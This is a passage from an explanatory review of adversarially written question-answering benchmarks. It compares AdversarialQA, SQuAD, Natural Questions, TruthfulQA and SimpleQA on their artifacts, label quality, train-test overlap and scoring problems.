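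The ordinary questions used to train the adversaries also differed. AdversarialQA's adversaries were trained on SQuAD, whose writers worked from a passage, as AdversarialQA's did. Kaushik and colleagues' adversaries were trained on Natural Questions, whose questions came from people who had not seen the passage. BERT scored 73.3 EM on held-out questions from Natural Questions, but only 32.5 and 63.8 on the two test sets of standard questions by crowdworkers. Writers could therefore have fooled it with fairly ordinary questions, so fooling it would be a poor sign of a question's value.

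Adding the base data back to the training set can keep scores steady on questions from the same source while they fall on other tests. When Kaushik and colleagues combined the 23,100 original questions with the fooled set, RoBERTa's score on held-out original questions hardly changed (73.5 to 72.6 EM). But its score on SQuAD fell from 61.9 to 58.2, and its average over the 12 tests fell from 46.6 to 42.2. Adding standard questions instead raised the average to 47.7, and adding the random set raised it to 47.0. Bartolo and colleagues found that mixing removes the loss on SQuAD, but SQuAD was the source of their base data.

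The published scores for ELECTRA on the combined data are unreliable. With the fooled set added, ELECTRA's F1 is identical to BERT's on 11 of the 12 tests, almost certainly because of a copying error.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues also assigned workers at random, but found that adversarial data was better. They trained ELECTRA on 2,000 questions from each of two groups, one with a bonus for beating the adversary and one with no adversary. The adversarial group's data gave a higher F1 on all 12 of the outside tests that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

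| Test | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 16.5 | 36.6 |
| DROP | 28.1 | 43.4 |
| TextbookQA | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 65.4 |
| SQuAD | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 52.0 | 58.8 |

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues' adversary had answered almost all of the questions correctly, so their experiment mainly tests the effect of trying to fool a model. It is closer to Kaushik and colleagues' random set than to their fooled set. Three people had also checked every question, which should have removed more mistakes. The two studies don't conflict over whether to keep only the questions that fooled the model, because Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues never tested that.

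The results conflict on whether training on questions written to fool a model helps with ordinary tests. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues used a stronger model as the adversary than Kaushik and colleagues did, so their workers may have had to be more inventive. Their passages were also longer than Kaushik and colleagues' 100-word passages, which gave workers more to ask about.

The amount of data could matter too. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues expect adversarial questions to help most when there are few of them, because they are more varied. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets reduced the advantage of adversarial data on the outside tests from 6.8 points to 4.0. But in Wallace, Williams and colleagues' entailment study, ordinary data was better in the first four rounds and adversarial data was better after twenty rounds.

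Some of the advantage may also be due to chance. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs. SearchQA accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, and its score ranged from 16.5 to 37.4 across their twenty ways of collecting questions. Kaushik and colleagues used ten runs and larger training sets, so their averages are more reliable, apart from the copying errors.

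Fooling the adversary more often did not bring further gains. The bonus without suggested questions gave an outside average of 58.8, the highest of all twenty settings. The two settings where the adversary failed most often, more than 9% of the time in each, averaged 55.2 and 55.5. These settings also supplied workers with questions and answers, so the failure rate may not have caused the lower averages, but there is no sign that it is a good measure of how useful the data will be.

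### Synthetic adversarial questions

Another way to get more from adversarial writing is to train a program to imitate it. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes the method, which Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues later used for the adversary in their experiment. It works as follows:

1. A model selects spans in a passage that could be answers.
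2. BART, trained on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions, writes a question for each span.
3. Six question-answering models answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays.
4. If fewer do, but at least two of the six agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. The program discards the rest.

This produced 314,811 questions about SQuAD's training passages. The researchers trained RoBERTa on these first, then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They also tried adding 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages.

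To test the models, they randomly assigned each new crowdworker one model to try to fool, with a $0.50 bonus for each success that an expert confirmed. The last column of the table shows how often workers succeeded, averaged over workers. The other columns are F1 scores.

| Training data | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
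| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, with synthetic questions about SQuAD's passages | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, with another 1.5 million synthetic questions | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding AdversarialQA doubled RoBERTa's score on D(RoBERTa) but reduced the fooling rate by only about three percentage points. Synthetic questions brought modest gains on AdversarialQA but halved the fooling rate. A higher score on a fixed adversarial test is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to fool with new questions. The extra 1.5 million questions brought no further benefit here, though each model was tested by only 30 to 40 workers.

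Training on synthetic questions also improved performance on nine of the 12 outside tests. Compared with training on SQuAD and AdversarialQA alone, the largest training set raised F1 on SearchQA from 25.5 to 34.3 but lowered it on TriviaQA from 70.8 to 65.5.

Human-written adversarial questions also helped with ordinary tests when combined with SQuAD. Adding AdversarialQA raised RoBERTa's average F1 on six of the tests from 60.9 to 64.2. About half of this gain came from Natural Questions, where the score rose from 58.5 to 68.7. Kaushik and colleagues, by contrast, saw losses when they added their fooled set to ordinary data. AdversarialQA's stricter screening of writers might be one reason for the difference. But the researchers had no comparison model trained on 30,000 additional ordinary questions, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

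A separate test of the question generator suggests that adversarial examples help with ordinary questions only when added to standard ones. The researchers trained RoBERTa entirely on synthetic questions, using the same number from each version of the generator. On SQuAD, it scored 82.6 F1 when the generator had been trained on SQuAD, 80.1 when it had been trained on AdversarialQA, and 84.7 when it had been trained on both. The gain from using both could be due to the amount of data, because the combined generator had four times as many training questions as the SQuAD one.

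The AdversarialQA generator also made more mistakes. In samples of 30 questions, 77% of its were valid and matched the intended answer, compared with 90% for the SQuAD generator and 93% for the combined one. Difficult questions seem harder to imitate correctly, which makes the filtering step more important. The filter may also make the final questions less adversarial, because it tends to keep questions that the six models agree on.

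### Larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the randomized comparison with a large general-purpose model. The closest later experiment is in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), which used a three-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA as the adversary, roughly ten times the size of the large BERT. Training on the collected multiple-choice questions produced small gains on the standard datasets and no significant gains on the adversarial ones. However, the models trained on them were much smaller than the adversary, so the experiment doesn't show what a large model would learn.

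Ho and colleagues are more optimistic in their survey. They report that additional adversarial data improved UnifiedQA's performance on out-of-domain tests, and they expect such data to remain useful even for very large models. Attributing the improvement to adversarial writing would require comparing it with the improvement from the same amount of standard data.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compared versions of GPT-2 and BERT and found no strong link between a model's size and its robustness to a change of dataset. Today's models are far larger and learn from much broader data before any training on a particular test, so a few thousand extra questions, adversarial or not, would probably change their reading ability much less than they changed BERT's.

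## How do adversarial sets compare with SQuAD and Natural Questions as tests?

A score on Natural Questions comes closest to the success rate a user would see, because its questions came from people who wanted to know the answers. AdversarialQA is better for finding weaknesses that an ordinary test would miss, but a low score on it doesn't show how often those weaknesses would matter in use. SQuAD is weaker for both purposes, mainly because the people who wrote its questions reused so much of the passages' wording.

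### How Google built Natural Questions

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from queries of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google within a short time. They picked out the questions using simple rules, such as checking whether a query started with "who" and a verb. They then ran each question through the search engine and kept it if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results.

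About 50 annotators received the questions with their pages. They took 80 seconds per question on average and worked in three steps:

1. Judge the question before seeing the page. Annotators rejected 14% of the questions, for example because they were ambiguous, asked for an opinion or assumed something false.
2. Mark a long answer, which is the earliest paragraph, table or list on the page that contains all the information needed. For another 37% of the questions, they found none.
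3. Mark a short answer within the long one, such as a name or a date, or choose "yes" or "no". They did this for 36% of the questions. The remaining 13% have only a long answer.

The question "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" has a long answer, which is a paragraph about Booth's appearance, and a short answer, "jet-black". A question about why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R" has only a long answer, because no short phrase on the page explains it.

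Natural Questions has 307,373 training questions with one annotation each, and about 15,700 development and test questions with five each. A model receives the whole page and has to decide whether the page contains an answer. If at least two of the five annotators marked an answer, the model must give one that an annotator marked, and otherwise it must give no answer.

The Natural Questions task is harder than SQuAD's, where the model receives a short passage that always contains the answer. Researchers who compare the two datasets therefore often simplify Natural Questions. Bartolo and colleagues, for instance, gave their models only the paragraph with the answer and left out tables.

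### Cues that remain in natural questions

The people who typed the queries in Natural Questions hadn't seen the page, so they couldn't copy its wording or pick an answer first and build a question around it. That removes the main source of word overlap in SQuAD, but much overlap remains, and 42% of the questions that Bartolo and colleagues sampled had explicitly stated answers. Some of the overlap may come from the search engine, since search engines tend to favor pages that contain the words of the query.

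Kwiatkowski and colleagues evidently expected word overlap to be useful. They gave their best baseline model each candidate paragraph's position on the page and the number of words it shared with the question. They don't report how much either feature contributed.

In Natural Questions, position alone is a strong cue. A baseline that always chose the first paragraph of the page found an accepted long answer for 37.8% of the development questions that had one. Its F1 was only 27.8, because it also answered the questions that had no answer. The best trained baseline had an F1 of 54.8. Some of this regularity comes from Wikipedia, where the opening paragraph usually summarizes the article. Some is an artifact of the instructions, which told annotators to mark the earliest suitable answer and so made early answers more common than they would otherwise be.

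The format of the pages in Natural Questions adds a difficulty unrelated to understanding the question. About a fifth of the long answers are tables or table rows, and 6% are lists or list items. The best baseline scored 65.1 F1 on questions answered by a paragraph, but 32.0 on those answered by a list. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format also explains why rankings on Natural Questions are such a poor guide to how much models rely on shortcuts.

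The mix of questions in Natural Questions is natural only in a limited sense. Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out short queries because they wanted more complex ones, and their rules mostly excluded "how to" questions. Bowman and Dahl add that people ask a search engine only what they think it can handle. Someone using a chatbot in 2026 may well ask for things that people would not have typed into a search box before 2019.

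### How reliable are the answers?

Four experts reviewed a sample of 139 annotated answers and agreed on a verdict for each. They accepted 90% of the long answers and 84% of the short ones, but they called about a third of each "correct (but debatable)". For example, when the question was who first saw Earth from space, an annotator marked a paragraph about Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, but the paragraph doesn't establish that his spacecraft had a window.

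Short answers also vary in wording. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate a question about where blood goes after leaving the heart's right ventricle. Fourteen marked "to the lungs" or part of it, six marked something more precise, and five thought no short answer was adequate. With a single reference answer, an exact-match score would depend heavily on which annotator supplied it. AdversarialQA has only one reference answer per question and Natural Questions has up to five, so this problem affects AdversarialQA more.

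The variation also complicates comparisons between models and people. On short answers, a single annotator scored 57.5 F1 against five others. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the most popular choice among 20 annotators, the score rose to 75.7. A model trained on thousands of annotations can learn what annotators usually mark, so it could outscore a single person without being a better reader.

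### Overlap between training and test questions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues divided Natural Questions at random into training, development and test sets. No two questions are identical, but 79% of the pages in the development set are also in the training set. One of their baselines, which copied the long answer from the most similar training question, scored 32.4 F1, slightly better than choosing the first paragraph.

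In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured this overlap in a version of Natural Questions that provides no page, so a model must search Wikipedia for the answer or recall it from training. They found that 63.6% of the test questions share an answer with at least one training question.

A shared answer isn't necessarily a problem, because many different questions have the answer "India". To find repeated questions, Lewis and colleagues compared each of 1,000 test questions by hand with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. For 32.5% of the test questions, the training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matches a training question with "does" instead of "plays". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed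 by only a word or two.

They then scored several models on each group of questions. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) and DPR search Wikipedia before answering, while T5 and BART answer without searching. The last row shows scores for a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question. All scores are exact match (EM).

| Model | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
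|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying program did as well as BART overall, and BART answered almost nothing that it hadn't seen in training. T5 beat FiD on repeated questions but was far behind on new ones, so the overall scores understate FiD's advantage on new questions.

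Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are more likely to be in the training set, so the questions in the last column tend to have rarer answers. The effect should also be smaller when the model receives the page, since it can read the answer instead of recalling it.

AdversarialQA avoids the problem within its own data, because its training and test questions are about different articles. That doesn't help if a model has learned from the published development questions of any of these datasets, which is a real possibility for models trained on much of the web.

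### What the scores estimate

If a test contains a random sample of the questions people ask, a model's score estimates its success rate on all of them. An adversarial test estimates something narrower, which is how often the model succeeds on questions that another model got wrong. The two quantities are related as follows:

overall accuracy = (share the adversary gets right × accuracy on those) + (share it gets wrong × accuracy on those)

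An adversarial test measures a model's accuracy only on questions that the adversary gets wrong. It doesn't measure how common such questions are or how well the model being tested does on the rest. AdversarialQA is even further from ordinary use, because its writers deliberately looked for questions that the adversary would get wrong.

Testing only on questions that a model gets wrong makes small improvements easy to see. Bowman and Dahl point out that telling 98.0% accuracy from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test questions as telling 80% from 81%. Suppose an adversary answers 9,800 of 10,000 ordinary questions correctly, and the test consists of the 200 it gets wrong. A new model that corrects ten of these errors and makes no new ones raises accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1% on the ordinary questions, but from zero to 5% on the test.

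Now suppose that another model corrects 100 of the errors but makes 120 new ones elsewhere. It scores 50% on the test, ten times the careful model's score, although its accuracy on ordinary questions has fallen to 97.8%. Bowman and Dahl warn that the method rewards models like this one for being "different without being better".

Real models can also change places between the two kinds of test. In Bartolo and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 SQuAD training questions, BERT and RoBERTa had these F1 scores:

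| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| Natural Questions (simplified) | 68.2 | 62.8 |
| D(BiDAF) | 49.3 | 53.8 |

BERT and RoBERTa scored about the same on SQuAD, but BERT did better on Natural Questions, which consists of questions people had asked Google, and RoBERTa did better on D(BiDAF), which consists of questions written to defeat BiDAF. Neither set of questions was written to defeat BERT or RoBERTa, so that can't explain the difference. When Bartolo and colleagues trained the two models on any of the three parts of AdversarialQA instead, BERT still led on Natural Questions and RoBERTa on D(BiDAF), though BERT's lead shrank to between 0.8 and 2.9 points.

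Based on these scores alone, someone building a search tool in 2020 would have had reason to choose BERT. Someone worried about unusual or tricky wording might have chosen RoBERTa, but they couldn't have worked out from the 4.5-point difference how many of their users' questions the choice would affect.

### Do the rankings usually agree?

Such reversals seem to be exceptions, at least among models that differ a lot. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 kinds of model from 2016 to 2020 on each of 32 datasets, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. SQuAD and Natural Questions had a tau of 0.84, meaning they ranked about 92% of model pairs in the same order. DROP, whose question writers worked against BiDAF, had a tau of 0.77 with SQuAD and 0.69 with Natural Questions. The 0.69 was the lowest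 among the six human-written datasets they compared, but those two datasets still ranked about 84% of pairs in the same order. DROP's focus on arithmetic could explain the lower agreement as easily as its use of an adversary could.

This looks inconsistent with Štefánik and colleagues' result for Natural Questions, but the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues trained each model on the dataset they tested it on, so the models could adapt to its format. They also compared rankings with each other rather than with shortcut reliance.

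ReCoRD is a fill-in-the-blank dataset that excludes every question its adversary, a model called SAN, answered correctly. Liu and colleagues found that ReCoRD and SQuAD gave different rankings for models weaker than SAN but similar rankings for stronger ones. A test built from an adversary's failures may therefore be poor for comparing models weaker than the adversary but reasonable for comparing stronger ones.

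However, agreement between rankings is weak evidence that a test measures reading. Liu and colleagues also generated artificial datasets whose passages and questions contained no natural language, and one of these ranked the models much as the human-written datasets did. Apparently, two tests can rank models similarly even if they reward only some of the same abilities, such as matching related words.

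### Bowman and Dahl's objection, and the replies

Bowman and Dahl accept that ordinary benchmarks have serious faults but argue that collecting questions that a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix them. They want a benchmark to cover the full range of skills the task needs, to have reliable labels, to be large enough to detect real differences, and to discourage socially harmful biases. Selecting questions the model fails makes a test harder but doesn't ensure any of these qualities, and it can reduce coverage by removing questions that test skills the model already has.

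An experiment by Phang and colleagues may show this happening. When they filtered test sets with stronger adversaries, nearly all models scored lower, but on three of the four datasets the weakest scored slightly higher. They suggest that a weak adversary leaves in examples that simple rules of thumb get wrong, while a strong adversary gets those examples right, so the filter removes them. If they are right, the weakest models scored higher because the filter had removed examples that would have caught them using shortcuts.

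Kiela and colleagues answer similar objections in their paper on Dynabench, though they don't mention Bowman and Dahl. They argue that the worst case matters more than the average, but concede that adversarial writing can produce unnatural text. One practical remedy they offer is to start from real text. In their sentiment task, writers who edited sentences from real reviews until the model got them wrong produced more varied sentences than writers who started from scratch.

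Bowman and Dahl raised the concern that adversarial collection makes data less diverse. Wallace and colleagues cited this concern and responded with a twenty-round experiment, in which the statements written against a retrained model were the most varied. Models trained on those statements also did best on the specialists' test, so the data must have covered a fair range of what the task requires.

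That reply is good for training data but only partial for tests. Wallace and colleagues kept the statements that failed to fool the model, so their data, unlike AdversarialQA, could still cover skills the model already had. Their experiment also used only ten passages and a different task.

As an alternative, Bowman and Dahl suggest having experts add examples to fill gaps in a crowdsourced test, or paying crowdworkers a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions. Either could reduce artifacts without an adversary, but only after someone notices the gap or the overused wording. Size is a greater obstacle, since by their optimistic estimate, 500,000 test examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They also don't see natural queries as the solution, because these depend on a particular product and, in the case of Natural Questions, have many disputed short answers.

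Both sides would combine ordinary and adversarial testing, so they are closer than they appear in their papers. They disagree mainly about which should be the standard measure of progress. Bowman and Dahl have the better argument here, because a test that leaves out every question the adversary model could answer can't show whether a new model is better overall.

### Choosing between them

| | SQuAD | Natural Questions | AdversarialQA |
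|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Crowdworkers who could see the passage | Google users who had not seen the page | Crowdworkers who could see the passage and the adversary's answers |
| Known artifacts | Heavy word overlap, easy matching of answer types | Early answers, repeated questions, some word overlap | Some word overlap, comparisons that allow a guess between two options |
| Coverage | Mostly facts stated outright in a short passage | Longer factual queries for which Google found a Wikipedia page | Only questions that beat one of three models, with fewer dates and numbers |
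| Label quality | People score 86.8 F1 | Experts accept 84% of short answers; five annotations per test question | At least one of three validators matched the answer; people score 74 to 79 F1 |
| Dependence on a model | None | A search engine chose the pages | Strong, especially for BERT, RoBERTa and their relatives |
| Lifespan | Models outscored people within three years | The best baseline in 2019 was far below pooled annotators | In 2020, RoBERTa was 4 F1 below people on D(BiDAF) and 21 below on D(RoBERTa) |

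The best test of how a system will do in use is a random sample of questions from its own users. Natural Questions is the best substitute of the three if those users ask the kinds of questions people ask a search engine. If the system was trained on Natural Questions, its score on questions without a match in the training set is more informative than its overall score.

AdversarialQA is more useful for checking whether a new training method helps with questions that don't repeat the passage's wording. Developers also need an ordinary test, to detect any loss on easier questions, and human scores on the AdversarialQA questions for comparison. To learn how easily people can fool a particular system, they have to ask people to try to fool it.

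SQuAD remains convenient for comparing a model with older published results or checking that a scoring program works. SQuAD, Natural Questions and the adversarial sets are all unlikely to distinguish between the best models of 2026. Those models write answers in their own words instead of selecting a span from the passage, so an exact-match score may depend more on how they phrase an answer than on whether they understood the passage.

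## What happens when the questions are written against large language models?

Researchers have since written questions against large language models in much the same way, but mostly to test knowledge rather than reading. The best-known of these benchmarks are TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and all three have flaws. TruthfulQA's worst flaws were in its multiple-choice options, SimpleQA's worst flaw was that its questions were repetitive, and many of the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong.

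### Current scores on AdversarialQA

No leading model of 2025 or 2026 appears to have a reliable published AdversarialQA score. GPT-4, an older model, scored very low in Shaier and colleagues' tests, mostly because of how it worded its answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) charts results on a test called "Dynabench SQuAD", which could be AdversarialQA, the first round of question answering on Dynabench, or a later round.

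The scoring is the main obstacle. For example, the reference answer to the question about whom Luther credited for his marriage is "the Lord". If a model replies "Luther credited the Lord for his marriage", EM is 0. F1 is only 0.29, because just one of the six words that count is in the reference answer. Bartolo and colleagues used a 40% threshold, so their interface would have treated this correct answer as a failure.

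One remedy is to have a second model compare the response with the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), using mathematics problems whose answers a program could check by rule. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. A model about 400 times larger reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it.

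Answer matching would probably work on AdversarialQA too, but each question has only one reference answer, and a matcher might reject a valid alternative. Researchers would also have to rescore the human answers the same way, because the published human scores of 74 to 79 F1 are based on word overlap. The best current models would very likely do at least as well as people. This prediction is based on RoBERTa, which was already within about four points of people on D(BiDAF) in 2020, and not on a measurement of current models.

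### Three rules for accepting a question

Large language models are harder to fool than earlier models. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) attributes this to their greater knowledge and to how little people can see of how they reach an answer. None of the three later tests relied on ordinary crowdworkers, and each used a different rule for what counts as beating the model.

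| Test | Writers | Adversary | A question qualifies if |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (2021) | The researchers | GPT-3 | GPT-3 doesn't answer it correctly every time |
| SimpleQA (2024) | OpenAI's paid trainers | Four models, mostly versions of GPT-4 | At least one of the four answers is wrong |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Outside contributors | Several leading models | The models fail or, on multiple choice, do worse than guessing on average |

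### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. One question was what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a common but false belief. They tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write the other 380 without testing them.

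In the main version of the test, a model writes its own answer and a person judges it. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score by giving that reply every time. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how often an answer was both truthful and informative. On that measure, GPT-3 scored 21% and the person 87%.

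Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The researchers had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 could answer, which could have caused this pattern, but it also appeared in model families not used in the filtering. Larger models did better on ordinary factual questions with the same sentence structure, so the wording probably wasn't the cause either. Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to larger models being better at imitating the web text they learn from, including its mistakes.

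The filtering did affect models related to the adversary. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that two other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the 380 unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. The paper set out to create a new set of questions matching the old one, to check whether models had learned TruthfulQA's published answers. It could not do this for the filtered questions because the version of GPT-3 used to select them was no longer available. AdversarialQA has less of this problem because anyone can retrain its three adversaries, though the retrained models would not be exact copies.

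Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are doubtful. An outside checker disagreed with 7 of 100, and the evaluation marked 6% of the human participant's answers as false. Lin and colleagues suspect that hurried mistakes by these two people inflated both figures. Other reference answers will go out of date, such as the one to "When did the most recent pandemic occur?"

### Answering without the question

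TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which each question has one correct answer and usually four or five incorrect ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) and Mark Kurzeja found that two tricks can often identify the correct answer without the question.

One trick is to rule out any option that would make another option true, since only one can be correct. For example, a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" offers both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" as its subject. These mean the same thing, so both must be wrong. The other trick is to pick the odd one out. Three of the four options for that question involve drugs, and the fourth, the loss of childhood innocence, is correct.

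Turner applied the tricks to 256 questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 22.4% |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Both tricks, in theory | 79.6% |
| Both tricks, carried out by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 at its release, with the question | 60% |

The 79.6% may be slightly too high because of a labeling error that Turner acknowledges. The 66.6% is a practical result, but Gemini's knowledge of the subject could have influenced which option it called odd. Even so, a method that never uses the question should not outscore GPT-4.

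The artifact is a by-product of the main version of the test, for which Lin and colleagues wrote several paraphrases of each false answer so that graders would recognize it in different words. Their original multiple-choice procedure was less vulnerable to the artifact because it calculated the probability the model assigned to each option separately. Other researchers later began showing models all the options at once, so a model could compare the options and find the odd one out.

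In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a two-choice version. They paired each correct answer with one incorrect answer that expressed the misconception and, where possible, had a similar format and length. They also argued that past scores were probably valid. If models had been using the extra options as clues, capable ones should have done better on the original version, but nearly all did better with two choices.

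That argument rules out heavy use of the shortcut but not moderate use, because guessing succeeds half the time with two choices and less than a quarter of the time with the original options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions. If it guesses the rest, it scores 80% with two choices and 69% with the original options. If it instead picks the odd one out on half of the questions it doesn't know, and this works 73% of the time, its score with the original options rises to 79%. The model would then be using the shortcut on a fifth of the test and still scoring slightly higher with two choices.

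### The two-choice version

Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It was right on 83% of held-out questions from the two-choice TruthfulQA.

Not all of that 83% is evidence of an artifact. Many of the options are complete statements, and a model can use information from its training data about "Puff the Magic Dragon" to choose between two statements about the song without seeing the question. Picking the true statement is much of what TruthfulQA is meant to test. The 68.9% that Namjoo and colleagues reached from six surface features is lower but easier to interpret, because their classifier used no information about the subject. They also report that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers.

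To clean the test, they repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the surface pattern and refitted the classifier. They then restored any pairs that didn't bring the pattern back. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2%. When they used AFLite to cut the test to the same size, the classifier still scored 58.1%. The comparison favors their method, because it removes pairs using the same six features that the classifier uses. Still, the result suggests that a general filter can leave behind a simple cue that a targeted one would remove.

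The surface pattern matters more if researchers use TruthfulQA for training. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Four other classifiers also improved significantly. On 131 naturally written pairs, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers.

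Namjoo and colleagues also applied the six features to Adversarial NLI and two ordinary datasets for the same task, SNLI and MultiNLI. The classifier ranked a positive example above a negative one 64% of the time on MultiNLI, 59% on SNLI and less than 58% on Adversarial NLI, compared with 50% by chance. Writing examples against a model may have reduced these cues, although the datasets also differ in their texts and writers.

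### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The model has to answer from memory in its own words, so there are no multiple-choice options to exploit.

While writing SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's trainers saw answers from four of the company's models and could keep a question if at least one answer was wrong. This is a fairly weak requirement. If each model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is still 59%. SimpleQA can therefore include many questions that the four models usually answer correctly, most of which AdversarialQA's rule would have rejected.

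The checks were stricter than AdversarialQA's. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched. The trainers also had to find supporting pages on at least two different websites. Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of the questions to a third trainer, whose answers disagreed with the reference 56 times. They attributed 15 of these disagreements to the automatic grader and 13 to mistakes by the third trainer. The other 28 exposed real faults, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. They estimate an error rate of about 3%. This could be too low, because it misses any mistake that all three trainers made, for instance by relying on the same web page.

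SimpleQA was also difficult for models that had not served as adversaries, so its difficulty was not specific to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Claude declined to answer far more often and was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o.

The main problem was repetition. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found 119 questions, probably by the same writer, about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They blame badly designed incentives, which probably encouraged trainers to reuse a kind of question that worked. Dates made up about a third of the answers, so a model that was bad at dates would have done badly overall.

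Haas and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions. The table shows how each stage changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted.

| Stage | Questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source and drop near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
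| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all the reference models answer | 1,000 | 55.6 |

At the fifth stage, Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. That is 12%, about four times Wei and colleagues' estimate of the error rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues had already selected for harder questions. When choosing among similar questions earlier, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and such questions are more likely to have wrong reference answers.

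Accepting a range of numbers as correct raised the score by almost two points without changing the questions. The original grader would reject 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Letting models answer in their own words avoids the shortcuts of multiple choice but makes grading errors like this more likely.

Cleaning had made the test easier, so in the last stage Haas and colleagues made it harder again to leave room for progress. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered all 73 of the discarded questions correctly, dropping them would have cut its score by about three points, and the actual drop was almost exactly that. The finished test therefore depends on the three models used for selection. One of them, GPT-4o, scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, a significant fall. The scores of two later Claude models fell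 by a similar amount, but those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 scored 52.3, just behind Gemini. Much newer models have since replaced all of these.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test that starts from questions many users are interested in and keeps only those that are hard for models. This prevents one writer's interest in a topic, such as Colombian towns, from skewing the test. But the final set still doesn't match the mix of questions users ask, because the easy ones have been removed.

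### Humanity's Last Exam

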